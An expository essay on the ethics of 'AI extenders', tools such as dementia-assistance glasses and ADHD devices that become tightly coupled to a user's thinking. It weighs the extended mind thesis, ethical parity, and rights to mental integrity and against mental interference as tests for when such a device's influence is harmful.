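# Which interventions in human thinking by AI extenders are harmful or unethical

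## What AI extenders are and how they act on a mind

In *AI Extenders* (2019), the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and the philosopher Karina Vold introduced the term "AI extenders" for AI tools that work so closely with one person's thinking that the person loses an ability when the tool is removed. They expected such tools to modify people deeply, and wrote that it was therefore important to determine "what kinds of interventions and intrusions are potentially dangerous or unethical". They put this question to philosophers of mind and psychologists. They sorted the ethical worries into groups, from lost skills to outside interference, but offered no test that a designer, doctor or user could apply to tell a harmful intervention from a harmless one.

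### Extending, outsourcing and learning

*AI Extenders and the Ethics of Mental Health* (Vold and Hernández-Orallo, 2022) defines an AI extender as a kind of cognitive extender. A cognitive extender is a physical or virtual thing outside the head that works closely with a person to enable or improve thinking. When it is absent, the person loses all of that benefit or more. For a cognitive extender to count as an AI extender, some AI technology has to be directly responsible for the ability that the tool and its user produce together.

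The clause about absence distinguishes an extender from a tool that teaches. Suppose a student correctly answers 50 questions out of 100 alone and 80 with a tool. If the student later drops back to 50 without the tool, the whole gain of 30 has vanished and the tool was an extender. If the student drops to 40, unaided skill has also declined while the tool was in use. If the student still answers 75, most of the gain was ordinary learning.

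Hernández-Orallo and Vold use translation to show how extension differs from outsourcing and learning. Someone who gives a novel to a translation program and collects the finished text is outsourcing, and their own thinking doesn't change. Someone who studies the program's output, picks up its better solutions and later uses them without the program is learning. Extension lies between the two. A person who knows a little of both languages works with the program interactively and regularly, giving it the easy passages, keeping back those it tends to get wrong and correcting whatever makes no sense. Together they translate much better than either could alone, and the person's way of translating changes.

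A small notation keeps these cases apart. A is the person and E the tool.

| Notation | Meaning | In the translation example |
|---|---|---|
| A[E] | The person extended by the tool, as one thinker | The regular user who divides the work with the program |
| A + E | Person and tool as two cooperating parties | A translator and a separate system that share a project |
| A ← E | The tool replaces or overrides the person | The program translates the novel by itself |
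| Aᴱ | The person has absorbed what the tool does | The reader who has learned the program's solutions |
| A[∅] | The person with the extender gone | The regular user on a day without the program |

In A[E] the tool has no goals or projects of its own, which for Hernández-Orallo and Vold separates an extension from a collaboration. The relationship can change during use. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical busy father, Reko, who installs an assistant that schedules his tasks, drafts his messages and sometimes advises him to drop a commitment. It works well at first, but eventually his daily choices come from the app and he no longer feels in charge of them. A[E] has moved towards A ← E, although Reko chose the assistant himself and it still does roughly what he bought it for.

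### How close the tie has to be

The closeness of person and tool, which philosophers call coupling, comes in degrees. Vold and Hernández-Orallo borrow a list of its dimensions from the philosopher Richard Heersmink, which include how reliable the tool is, how much the user trusts it, how well it fits that particular user and how much it has transformed the way they work. These all describe a relation between user and tool, so the same app can be an extender for one person and a convenience for another. Telakivi and colleagues give the example of a taxi driver who always has a navigation app on, follows it instead of street signs and does not question it while things seem to go well. She knows the city very well with the app but could hardly find her way without it.

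Many useful technologies are not AI extenders. An occasional session with a robot therapist involves too little coupling between the person and the system. An augmented-reality treatment that cures a phobia doesn't qualify because the benefit remains after the headset comes off. A smart shoe that steadies the wearer's walk doesn't qualify either, because it plays no part in the wearer's thinking.

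It is harder to say whether chatbots are AI extenders. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite a survey in which 31% of US adults reported interacting with AI several times a day, but frequent use alone is not enough for coupling. They also note that the classic account of tools as parts of the mind required users to accept a tool's output automatically. Users of language models should not do this, because the models often sound confident when they are wrong, so the classic account would never count a careful user as extended. Margondai and colleagues prefer the idea of an AI extender because it drops this requirement. A programmer who checks every line of generated code can then still be an extended thinker, provided the programmer could no longer do the same work without the tool.

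Vold and Hernández-Orallo go further and claim that a tool coupled this closely is literally part of its user's mind. Other philosophers deny this, but one need not settle that dispute to ask what a person loses when the tool is gone.

### Helen, Lewis and a pair of glasses

Vold and Hernández-Orallo describe two invented people. One of them, Helen, is 80 and has had Alzheimer's disease for some years. She used to manage at home with paper labels and similar cues. Now she wears augmented-reality glasses, which overlay text and images on what she sees. They label objects, warn her of hazards as she handles things, show her where she left something, keep her diary, recognise the faces of family and friends, and guide her when she goes out.

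Her grandson Lewis is 10 and has ADHD, a disorder of attention and impulse control. His device tracks his movements, speech and gaze, makes recommendations through a game-like scoring system, and sends indicators to his teachers and family. His confidence, concentration and school results have improved. He is allowed to use the device in exams, which his classmates envy.

When Vold and Hernández-Orallo invented them, clinical technology could not yet do these things. The technology in Helen's half of the story has since come much closer to existing. In March 2026 CrossSense, an AI assistant for smart glasses, won the £1 million Longitude Prize on Dementia. *University of Sussex scientist part of the winning team* (Harris, 2026) describes glasses that label objects and highlight dangers such as a hot hob, with a voice assistant named Wispy that guides the wearer's attention, gives reminders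 and adapts to the wearer's habits as the dementia progresses. For *Meet Wispy, the AI assistant helping people with dementia*, Elton (2026) watched Carole Greig, a 71-year-old who lives alone, make a hot drink while Wispy told her to pour carefully and switch off the kettle, and that the milk was in the fridge. Greig is not yet in Helen's position. She had worn the glasses at only half a dozen sessions and still ran her household without them, though she expected that she might need something like them later.

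The Big Issue reported a preliminary study of the CrossSense glasses by a University of Sussex team, with 23 pairs, each made up of a person with dementia and a carer. The participants with dementia named 46% of household items correctly without the glasses, 82% while wearing them, and 78% an hour after taking them off. Because most of the gain remained, this looks more like learning than extension by the definition above, at least for naming objects. An hour is too short to show whether the names stay, though. The result may also be different when the glasses talk someone through a sequence of steps, which the naming scores don't measure.

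It is also unclear how well the glasses will work in ordinary homes. De Poli, Knapp and colleagues, who independently evaluated the prize's finalists, write in *Innovation by Design* (2026) that it is still an open question whether people would use such devices with confidence and whether the benefits would last.

### What a notebook could not do

Before AI, the standard example of a cognitive extender was a notebook in which a forgetful man writes down addresses. The notebook changes only when he writes in it, whereas an AI extender builds a model of its user and adjusts its behaviour to fit. Hernández-Orallo and Vold imagine one that detects which word or intonation a person tends to use just before making a compelling argument, and suggests that word to prompt more such arguments. Vold and Hernández-Orallo describe a system for a smoker who wants to quit. It learns which friends and places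 weaken the smoker's self-control and suggests a walking route that avoids them.

The smoker's case shows why an extender that adapts to its user can do more good or more harm. A good coach needs to know when somebody's self-control will be low, and a tobacco company would find that forecast just as useful. Hernández-Orallo and Vold expected the main trouble to come from extenders that monitor people to find the intervention that best improves some measured score, because these methods can degenerate into surveillance and manipulation.

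### Ways of intervening, and who intervenes

An intervention here is any act that changes how or what the user thinks, feels or wants. Extenders make several kinds possible, including soothing. Telakivi and colleagues illustrate soothing with Ilari, an imagined young athlete with ADHD whose anxiety sometimes drives him to bully his teammates.

| Way of acting | Example |
|---|---|
| Supplying information | Helen's glasses show the name of the person at the door |
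| Directing attention | The glasses highlight a hazard that Helen has overlooked |
| Prompting | Wispy gives the next step in making tea |
| Rewarding | Lewis's device turns his behaviour into a score |
| Soothing | Ilari's watch detects rising anxiety, buzzes and reminds him of a calming routine |
| Changing through an update | New software replaces the version that Helen has learned to rely on |
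| Ceasing to work | The glasses break down, or the maker withdraws the service |

Most of these reach the user as something to notice, such as a label, a buzz or a score. Ilari can ignore his watch. But an update or a breakdown changes what Helen can do without giving her anything to accept or refuse. A missed payment could have the same effect on the wearer as a technical fault such as a dead battery. According to the Alzheimer's Society's *'A friend in the house'*, the CrossSense glasses will cost £1,000, plus £50 a month for the Wispy app, and the system needs Wi-Fi.

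The maker is the most obvious source of interventions. It decides what the device does, what score the software optimizes, and when to update or stop supporting it. Third parties can also intervene. Vold and Hernández-Orallo mention hackers, clinicians or relatives who look at more data than was agreed, and officials who take a device away at an exam or an airport. Lewis's teachers are also third parties, because his device sends them reports that they can act on.

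Users also intervene on themselves, as Reko did when he installed his assistant, and as anyone does who sets a reminder for a time when their resolve may be weaker. Finally, a system can learn to produce new kinds of prompt that no engineer wrote and no user requested, which makes it less clear who is responsible. Suppose the maker set the software to raise Lewis's score, and it learned to make him slightly anxious because he then works harder. The maker chose the goal but not the method. It would still be odd to excuse the maker because nobody there had thought of anxiety.

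### Autonomy, manipulation, paternalism and consent

Any verdict on such cases draws on four ideas from ethics.

Autonomy means governing one's thoughts and actions by one's own reasons and values. (Engineers use the word differently, for machines that run without supervision.) A person can rely on aids and still be autonomous, and Helen may well have more autonomy with her glasses than without them. Vold and Hernández-Orallo add that autonomy includes being able to act safely on one's decisions, now and in the long run, so a device that fails without warning can damage autonomy even if it never steered its user.

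Manipulation is influence that is neither honest persuasion nor open force. Vold and Hernández-Orallo see a risk of manipulation wherever a device encourages an action without giving the user reasons for it. Philosophers disagree about what makes manipulation wrong, and a prompt without reasons is not always bad. The buzz on Ilari's wrist, for example, gives him no reasons but helps him do what he already wants to do.

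Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good without their agreement. Its kind motive distinguishes it from exploitation, but it still replaces the person's judgement with someone else's. Helen's glasses would be paternalistic if her family set them to hide the front door so that she stayed indoors. An extender could be both paternalistic and manipulative if it kept her in with a false warning of rain.

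Consent is valid when the person giving it is competent to decide, understands what they are permitting, and is free from coercion and manipulation. It can make an otherwise objectionable act acceptable, as in surgery. Vold and Hernández-Orallo ask for a strict rule that nobody may update or discontinue an extender, or access the data, without the user's informed consent. This rule works for software updates that arrive twice a year, but less well for a device that adjusts itself to Helen every day. Helen's illness may also eventually leave her unable to give valid consent.

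## Whether changing the device counts as changing the person's mind

Vold and Hernández-Orallo base their strict consent rule partly on the claim that if an AI extender is literally part of its user's mind, modifying it is comparable to modifying the brain. On this view, an engineer who rewrote the software in Helen's glasses overnight would have done something like operating on her in her sleep. If the glasses are only equipment, the engineer has altered something she depends on, which may still be wrong, but in a more familiar way.

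### Otto's notebook

The claim goes back to *The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Clark and Chalmers. They begin with the computer game Tetris, in which a player fits falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape in the imagination takes about a second, while rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. The implant's work seems clearly to be part of the player's thinking, and the button does the same work outside the skull. They conclude that if a process would count as thinking in the head, it also counts as thinking elsewhere, a claim known as the parity principle.

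Clark and Chalmers move from processes to beliefs with an example of two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere, so he looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address, because people keep their beliefs when they aren't thinking about them. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he also had the belief before he looked, and part of it was on paper. They reject the objection that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, because it adds a pointless step to every explanation of what he does, as if we had to explain Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory.

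The extended mind thesis is the claim that things outside the brain can be parts of a person's mind, though not everything a person uses qualifies. *Against Strong Ethical Parity* (Heinrichs 2017) summarises Clark and Chalmers's conditions: the thing must be a constant in the person's life and easily available, and the person must accept its information automatically, having consciously endorsed it at some earlier time. The thing can fail occasionally and still qualify, since brains also lose capacities temporarily, in sleep or drunkenness. The requirement of earlier endorsement is awkward for AI extenders, because Helen's glasses label things she has never seen before, whereas Otto wrote his own entries.

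Defenders of the rival embedded view accept that Otto depends on his notebook but deny that it is part of his mind. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink explain in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind* that, on this view, the notebook influences thinking that happens entirely inside the skin and skull. Heinrichs repeats a joke by two critics of the extended mind, in which a pencil thinks that 2+2=4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. He replies that Otto does the remembering and the notebook takes part in the process, so nobody has to believe that remembering happens in the notebook.

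Philosophers still dispute Clark and Chalmers's thesis that outside objects can be part of a person's mind. Levy (2011), in *Neuroethics and the extended mind*, sides with them despite the objection that such objects have no meaning of their own. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, judge that the thesis has gained popularity but that calling it dominant would be an exaggeration.

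### Levy's parity principle

Clark and Chalmers's parity principle is about what counts as thinking. Levy had earlier proposed an ethical counterpart, in a strong and a weak version. Written out in full, the strong version is an argument with three steps:

1. The mind extends into the outside things that a person uses for thinking.
2. Everything that contributes to the workings of a mind has an equal claim to protection.
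3. So altering those outside things is, other things being equal, morally on a par with altering the brain.

Levy states only the first step and the conclusion. Heinrichs points out that the conclusion doesn't follow without the second step, which he thinks is doubtful. A Tetris implant would do real cognitive work, yet few people would give it anything like the moral importance of the player's brain tissue. Heinrichs also argues that Otto would matter morally without his notebook, whereas the notebook matters only because of what it does for Otto. He accepts that this derived value can be very high. His objection is that being part of the mind isn't enough to make something as precious as the brain.

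The weak version requires only that people depend on outside aids, so a defender of the embedded view can accept it. On this version, altering an aid is on a par with making a similar change to a person's brain exactly to the extent that the reasons against changing the brain also apply to the aid. Suppose somebody alters Helen's glasses so that they give her the wrong names for her visitors. One reason against doing this to her memory is that she would act on falsehoods she couldn't check, and that reason applies fully to the glasses. The risk of bleeding during surgery doesn't apply at all. The worry about permanent damage applies only if nobody has kept a copy of the old settings.

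According to Danaher's *Why Internal Moral Enhancement Might Be Politically Better than External Moral Enhancement*, Levy wanted the principle to make people less alarmed about technologies that improve the brain directly, since they already accept many that improve thinking from outside. He also wanted it to make them more alarmed about interference with those outside aids. Someone who objects to deleting a person's memories by lobotomy should perhaps feel the same about deleting the information on that person's phone.

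DeMarco and Ford (2014), in *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle*, reject the strong version of the principle and substantially modify the weak one. They agree that the mind depends on outside props but argue against using the extended mind thesis to support a moral principle. Tesink and colleagues credit them with noting that props are easier to replace than brains and that consciousness is inside the brain. Danaher reports that critics have raised another difference: remembering something changes the memory and affects how a person perceives and plans, whereas a notebook entry stays the same.

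These differences are clear for a notebook but less clear for an AI extender, which keeps adapting to its user. A shop could replace Helen's glasses in a day, but not what the software had learned about her unless someone had saved it. The point about consciousness is stronger, because nobody thinks the glasses feel anything, though what they display directly becomes part of what Helen sees.

Heinrichs judges how much an outside aid matters mainly by how replaceable it is. If the brain could do the job alone, as with simple sums on paper, the aid is a mere tool. If the person needs some aid but a different one would serve, he calls it a scaffold, and he puts Otto's notebook here because photographs or even tattoos could take its place. An aid that nothing else can replace has the strongest claim to protection. His example is an imagined hearing implant that surgeons put in early in life and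 cannot replace later. Tampering with it would be nearly as grave as tampering with a natural inner ear, which would have some further protection as part of a human body.

On this measure, how much a device matters can change with technology, and presumably with the maker's business decisions. If a maker stops customers from moving their data to a rival's product, its own product becomes harder to replace, which makes changing or withdrawing it more morally serious.

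### Assault and mental integrity

According to Tesink and colleagues, the philosophers J. Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos used the extended mind thesis in 2016 to argue that criminal law should widen its idea of personal assault to include intentional harm to outside objects that are well enough integrated with a person's thinking. Clowes and colleagues write that, by this reasoning, if a smartphone had become part of its owner's mind, destroying it on purpose could be as abhorrent as an attack on the brain.

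Tesink and colleagues ask how the thesis would affect the right to mental integrity, a right against certain interferences with one's mind, modelled on the right to bodily integrity. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees respect for "physical and mental integrity" without defining the mental part. Tesink and colleagues start from what they consider an uncontroversial case of interference, in which someone intentionally alters a person's mental states by altering their physical basis. That basis is in Inga's brain, but if the thesis is true, some of Otto's is on paper. Tearing out the page with the museum's address would then infringe his right, just as rearranging Inga's memories would infringe hers.

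The right would also start to protect some devices. Rita Leggett, whom the research literature calls Patient R, had epilepsy and received a brain implant that warned her of coming seizures. She felt that it gave her new abilities. After several years the manufacturer, which was short of money, forced her to have it removed, and she suffered lasting distress. Tesink and colleagues argue that, on a view that confines the mind to the brain, the removal might infringe her right because of the anguish that followed. On the extended view, the removal itself would be an infringement because it took away part of her mind, and the anguish would make it more serious.

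Tesink and colleagues apply the same reasoning to prison, which separates people from their phones and other familiar aids, and conclude that imprisonment could infringe mental integrity as directly as a brain intervention. They work out what would follow from the extended mind thesis without endorsing it. A reader who finds this conclusion far-fetched could take it as a reason to doubt the thesis, or to doubt that the right to mental integrity should protect every part of an extended mind.

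Defenders of the embedded view see no need for such an expansion. As Clowes and colleagues present their reply, the law already protects people's property, and calling a notebook part of Otto inflates a claim about his belongings into a claim about his person. Worries about who can read his notes also arise whether or not the notes are part of his mind, so existing privacy rules can deal with them.

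However, property law is an awkward fit for AI extenders. Otto owned his notebook outright, but someone who buys the CrossSense glasses and pays monthly for the Wispy app presumably doesn't own the software that has adapted to her habits, only the glasses. If the maker ended the service, property law might well favor the maker. A defender of the embedded view could still answer that lawmakers should specially protect essential aids because people need them so much.

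Stronger privacy rules have their own difficulties. Palermos, whose book *Cyborg Rights* (2025) also deals with the rights of technologically extended people, proposed in 2023 that only the person whose mind a store of information extends should have access to it. Clowes and colleagues object that a cloud company could not follow this rule without knowing which of its customers' files belonged to somebody's mind. That depends on how a customer uses the files, not on what is in them, so the company would have to watch its customers closely to respect their mental privacy. Several people might also think with the same source, such as a machine-readable version of Wikipedia, which stays accurate because so many people can inspect it.

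### Trust without scrutiny

Otto's trust in his notebook creates the hardest problem for the extended view. Clowes and colleagues imagine an intruder who changes 53rd Street to 43rd Street in the notebook while Otto sleeps. On the extended view, Otto wakes up believing that the museum is on 43rd Street, and he goes there. He would have caught the change if he habitually checked his entries against a map, but by Clark and Chalmers's conditions, a notebook checked this way would not be part of his mind. The automatic trust that qualifies the notebook for protection as part of Otto's mind therefore also leaves him open to manipulation by anyone who gets hold of it.

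An AI extender can mislead its user without an intruder, because the device itself composes what the user sees. A programmer who checks every line of generated code has some defence against this. But Helen wears her glasses because she doesn't recognise faces, so she can't check the names they give her.

The thesis also makes it harder to distinguish influencing a person from being part of that person. We usually think of manipulation as coming from outside. If the glasses are part of Helen, their prompts look like one part of her mind acting on another, as a habit or a mood does, and it is hard to say who has interfered with her. A maker accused of manipulation might use this difficulty in its defence.

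Responsibility can shift in the same way. Clowes and colleagues describe Janet, a recruitment consultant who relies on an AI system that turns out to discriminate against some candidates. On the embedded view, the developer seems to be to blame, because its opaque tool influenced her. On the extended view, the decisions came from Janet's own extended mind, so she seems responsible for them.

One could reply that the maker is still outside Helen even if the glasses are part of her. This reply works well enough for an update, because somebody sends it, but less well for a prompt the device has learned to give by itself, such as one that makes Lewis anxious, because that influence would begin and end inside his extended mind.

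### Protecting the person before the device

Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, deals with this problem by giving the biological person the highest priority for protection, followed by devices that extend the mind, then outside aids that merely support it. His version of the right has two layers. The first protects the biological person from harmful bypassing influences, including those that come from the person's own device. Bypassing influences change a mental state without engaging the person's capacity to weigh reasons. The second layer protects the device from tampering by outsiders.

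The ranking follows from the asymmetry Heinrichs noticed between Otto and the notebook. A device gets its moral standing from the person it serves, so a device that manipulates that person undermines the source of its standing. Suppose Helen's glasses learned to frighten her because fear made her wear them longer. Cassinadri's ranking gives a reason to stop the glasses even if they are part of her mind. It also gives a reason against a relative switching them off as a joke.

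Cassinadri also thinks that Tesink and colleagues let devices qualify too easily. The criteria they mention are closeness to the brain, continuous interaction with mental processes and a significant role in the person's mental life. Patient S, another woman in the trial of Leggett's implant, had a device that met all of them. She had never thought of herself as epileptic, and the device's warnings made her feel sick all the time and not in control of what she would do. She felt estranged from herself, whereas Leggett came to see the device as part of who she was. Cassinadri would therefore extend the right only to devices that have become part of the user's self. The user has to experience the device as her own, and it also matters how well she can reflect on whether it serves her aims.

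This explains why the same implant could deserve protection in one patient and not in another. But a device could feel like part of its wearer because it flattered her, so the feeling alone is weak evidence. The ability to reflect is a better safeguard, but Helen will gradually lose it. If that ability were strictly required, her glasses would lose their protection when she needed them most.

Cassinadri's ranking puts the biological person first, but it is not always clear how to protect that person. Much of what Leggett suffered after the removal was harm to the biological person, since her seizures came back and she was in distress. If a device both manipulates its wearer and keeps her well, she may be harmed whether it is removed or left in place.

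### How much depends on the metaphysics

Whether changing the device counts as changing the person's mind probably matters less morally than the talk of assault suggests. Heinrichs argues that neither the extended view nor the brain-based view of the mind is enough to establish a moral conclusion. His example is two ethicists, Fenton and Alpert, who used the extended mind to argue that society should provide brain-computer interfaces to people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. Their actual reason was that the interfaces would give these people more autonomy and a better life, which is just as good a reason if the interface is only a tool.

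A case without the other harms shows what the thesis adds by itself. Someone alters the address in Otto's notebook at midnight and restores it at six, and Otto sleeps throughout. On the extended view, the intruder interfered with Otto's mind and he held a false belief for six hours, while on the embedded view the intruder meddled with his private notes. The act was wrong on either view, but it was a small wrong compared with sending Otto to the wrong street.

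The thesis could matter more in a legal dispute. Tesink and colleagues note that if withdrawing an extender infringes mental integrity in itself, there is less need to prove that the withdrawal changed the person's mental state. That would help someone like Helen, who might be unable to describe what she had lost. Lawmakers could give her the same help without deciding whether the extender is part of her mind, by requiring its maker to prove that a withdrawal was harmless.

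The thesis doesn't help distinguish good changes from bad ones. Clowes and colleagues describe a user whose augmented-reality display supplies facts about women's basketball. The maker finds and fixes a bug that produces wrong answers. On the extended view, the maker has changed what the user believes, much as the intruder changed what Otto believed. Yet hardly anybody would object to the fix, and the user might reasonably complain if the maker left the bug in place. The difference between the two cases may be whether the new belief is true and whether the change serves what the user wanted from the device. Levy holds that only the effects of an intervention matter morally, whereas the legal scholars Bublitz and Merkel also give weight to how it reaches the mind.

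## Whether an influence works through the person's reasoning

In a 2014 article on crimes against minds, Bublitz and Merkel call an intervention indirect if the person perceives it through the senses and psychological mechanisms then process it, even without any conscious thought. Conversation is indirect, and so is a subliminal image, which appears too briefly for the viewer to notice. A direct intervention, such as a drug or an electric current, reaches the brain by another route and works as a chemical or physical reaction.

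One argument is that the way an influence reaches a person matters because it affects how much control they keep. According to *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*, people who consciously perceive something can question it before it changes their beliefs or desires. They have less control over a stimulus they process subconsciously, and little or none over an electrical current that alters their mood.

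Almost everything an AI extender does is indirect in this sense. Helen's glasses act indirectly when they correctly name the visitor at her door, and so would Lewis's device if it made him anxious so that he worked harder. If control is what matters, it has to be examined separately from whether the influence is direct or indirect.

### Control without the route

Levy rejects the distinction altogether. In a talk, *Cognitive Enhancement* (2016), he argues that influences a person processes psychologically can destroy just as much control as direct ones, and that some direct interventions are harmless. He adds that indirect influences currently threaten autonomy far more often and more deeply, so the distinction isn't even a useful rule of thumb. His point about frequency is weaker than the rest. Indirect influence could be the more common threat simply because so few people have electrodes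 implanted in their brains.

Zohny, Lyreskog and colleagues (2023), in *The Mystery of Mental Integrity*, show more exactly where the distinction goes wrong. They describe three ways in which somebody might try to make you believe that the Earth is flat:

1. A speaker argues for it, and you hear the words and judge them.
2. A device stimulates your auditory cortex so that you hear the same words without any sound, and you judge them.
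3. A device stimulates your brain so that you come to believe it without considering the idea at all.

The second case is direct, but you have as much chance to disagree as in the first. You lose the chance to check the idea against your other beliefs only in the third. Zohny and colleagues point to a real experiment that resembles the second case. Three people played a Tetris-like game, and two of them told the third whether to rotate a block, using a machine that produced a flash of light by stimulating the third player's visual cortex. The senders sometimes gave false signals on purpose, so the receiver had to decide whether to trust each one. So the directness of an influence is only a rough sign that the person has lost control.

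Limiting the right to mental integrity to direct interventions in the brain would also give people less legal protection than they have now, according to *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*. The European Court of Human Rights has found harm to a person's psychological integrity where the media published defamatory statements and sexual photographs, which involved no direct intervention in the victim's brain.

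Zohny and colleagues reserve the term "mental integrity" for a narrower concern: influences that bypass reasoning and reliably leave people feeling alienated from their own mental states. This fits some patients with brain stimulators, but alienation is a poor warning sign for AI extenders. A device that adapts to its user can change that user in steps too small to feel foreign. Patient S, by contrast, felt estranged from herself because of warnings, even though she could presumably think about them as much as she liked.

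### Douglas's right against mental interference

Thomas Douglas, a philosopher at Oxford, gives the most detailed account of what is wrong with bypassing someone's reasoning. *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* (Douglas, 2024) begins with a hypothetical case in which your housemate, Lucien, has been a little gloomy and won't see a counsellor. While he sleeps, you put electrodes on his head and run a small current that lifts his mood for a week, with no other effects. You seem to have wronged him, but it is surprisingly hard to say how.

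Douglas accepts that the act is wrong partly because you gave Lucien no chance to refuse. That can't be the whole explanation, because a stranger who compliments your clothes also changes your mental state without giving you a chance to refuse, and does you no wrong. Interference with Lucien's autonomous or rational thought doesn't seem to complete the explanation, because the act still seems wrong when his reasoning is untouched. Douglas shows this with a version of the case in which the current only makes some drug-induced dreams less gloomy, and Lucien never remembers them.

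Douglas infers that people have a right against interference with their minds as well as their bodies. To test whether the wrong done to Lucien lies entirely in what was done to his body, he imagines a current that changes Lucien's neurons just as much but has no mental effect. This seems less serious than altering Lucien's dreams, or at least a different kind of wrong, and Douglas can find no better explanation of the difference than a right that also protects the mind.

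Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, make the same comparison with a barista who thinks a regular customer looks unwell. In one version she secretly puts a mild antidepressant in his coffee, and in the other a mild asthma medicine. Both drugs work for a few hours and interfere with his body to about the same degree, but Douglas and Forsberg find the antidepressant worse, or wrong in a further way. This kind of argument will do little to persuade a reader who sees no difference between the two cases. In *Protecting Minds* (2026), Douglas adds an argument that doesn't depend on such reactions. Douglas argues that people own themselves, and therefore their minds, and that ownership brings a right against interference.

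In the 2024 article, Douglas counted an influence as definite interference only if it worked by purely physical means, but he was already uneasy about this limit. Suppose you play Lucien a buzzing sound while he sleeps, instead of using a current. He recently got good news while a lamp was buzzing, and the association brightens his dream. This works through a mental process, but it seems intrusive in much the same way.

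The book extends the right to cover such cases. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026), the right protects people against actions that significantly alter their mental states through processes that do not respond to the reasons for or against the change. A subliminal image can make viewers like a drink whether or not the drink is any good. Loot boxes, packages of random prizes in computer games, can strengthen players' desire to keep playing through conditioning, whether or not they have any reason to continue. In *New Book*, a post for the Uehiro Oxford Institute, Douglas writes that both examples "likely fall within" the right's scope.

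### How much interference is too much

Without the word "significantly", the right would forbid many ordinary acts. Douglas gives the example of wearing perfume on a date, which can cause attraction without giving the other person any reason for it. Cassinadri lists the measures Douglas uses to separate significant interference from trivial: how many mental states it affects, how central or important they are, how large the change is and how long it lasts. By these measures, ordinary perfume is a trivial interference, but Cassinadri's example of a perfume that made everybody fall in love with the chemist who invented it would be significant.

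Each measure needs further interpreting. *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (2026), a short post on the book blog The Page 99 Test, suggests that a mental state can be important because many others depend on it, like a person's trust in scientific method, or because the person cares about it, like an attachment to a friend who died long ago. Douglas is unsure whether knock-on effects should count towards the size of an interference, such as when someone slips you a mood-lifting drug and your better mood leads to a passion for model trains.

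This question matters a lot for an extender because its individual effects are often tiny. Suppose Lewis's device makes him slightly more eager for approval each day. No single day's change would be significant by Douglas's measures, but the change over three years might be. So it seems better to apply the threshold to an influence's total effect over time, at least when a single device or maker is responsible for it.

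According to Cassinadri, the bioethicists Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel object that such a threshold is unclear, or at least hard to apply. They also object that the right is superfluous, because more familiar rights already explain what is wrong in these cases, and too demanding, because people have no general duty to avoid influencing one another's minds. Douglas's own research team has taken the last objection seriously. In its project description on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, the team says the most important objection is that recognizing the right might mean condemning some standard marketing techniques.

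Aas replies in *In defence of mental integrity* by comparing the mind with other things that have integrity, such as a body, a territory or a set of data. In each case, people protect a boundary so that the system inside it stays integrated. The mind's boundary differs from the one around a person's body or life, so a right to mental integrity would not be superfluous. Crossing that boundary without consent does not always have to count as a trespass, so the right need not demand too much. Aas admits that the right is still difficult to specify fully. His reply gives the boundary a purpose, but it does little to help a designer decide whether a particular prompt crosses it.

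Lawyers are less troubled by vagueness. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* points out that human rights law already uses open terms such as "private life" and a "minimum level of severity" for ill-treatment, which courts develop case by case. It also answers the worry about overreach by saying that human rights mainly bind states, not private parties. But companies usually make AI extenders, so a right limited in this way would do little to constrain them. Relying on courts to clarify the terms is also a problem, because the maker has to choose the device's prompts before a court rules on them.

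The objection that the right is superfluous seems weaker than the objection that it is vague. Rights over one's body don't explain the difference between the barista's two cups, and an extender usually changes its user without touching the body.

### A reminder, a streak and a voice

The easiest way to apply Douglas's test is to ask what would happen if the reasons were different. When Helen's glasses remind her of a doctor's appointment at three, they change what she intends to do by giving her relevant information. If her daughter has just told her that the doctor cancelled, she can disregard the reminder. The buzz from Ilari's watch directs his attention to something he can think about. A reminder that repeated every two minutes until Helen got up would be different, because annoyance would get her up whether or not she had anywhere to go.

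Points are harder to judge. The score from Lewis's device may reflect how well he concentrated, which gives him information to reason with. Suppose the maker adds a streak, a count of consecutive days of use that resets to zero if he misses one. Later, the exercises stop helping him, and he knows it. If he loses interest, his desire to use the device was responding to reasons. If he carries on because he can't bear to lose a 90-day streak, the streak is working more like a loot box.

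The streak doesn't count as a reason just because Lewis values it, since he values it because the maker put it there. If valuing it were enough, a loot box would count as a reason too. Even so, the interference is trivial if the streak only gives Lewis a mild wish to do five more minutes of spelling. It is significant if he feels a need to keep the streak that makes him leave his friends every afternoon.

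A tone of voice can carry information too. If Wispy sounds urgent only when the hob is hot, the urgency is evidence of danger, and the wearer has good reason to respond to it. If it uses the same tone for a subscription offer, the wearer will feel alarm that has nothing to do with the merits of the offer. A warm voice that makes all advice more pleasant to hear is like perfume, and most people would accept it. But an extender could learn which sounds accompanied Ilari's best days and play them to get a particular response from him. That would be close to the buzzing lamp, although Ilari, unlike Lucien, would be awake and might have asked for help with his moods.

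So reminders, streaks and voices can't be judged ethical or unethical as types of feature, because the same streak may inform one child and make another feel compelled to continue. A maker could find out which effect a feature has by truthfully telling some users that an exercise no longer benefits them, then measuring how many continue.

### When the influence is an argument

Douglas and Forsberg note that a persuasive argument can cause significant mental changes, but they doubt that it would infringe anyone's mental integrity, even without consent. Recent experiments give reason to ask how far this holds when an AI system makes the argument.

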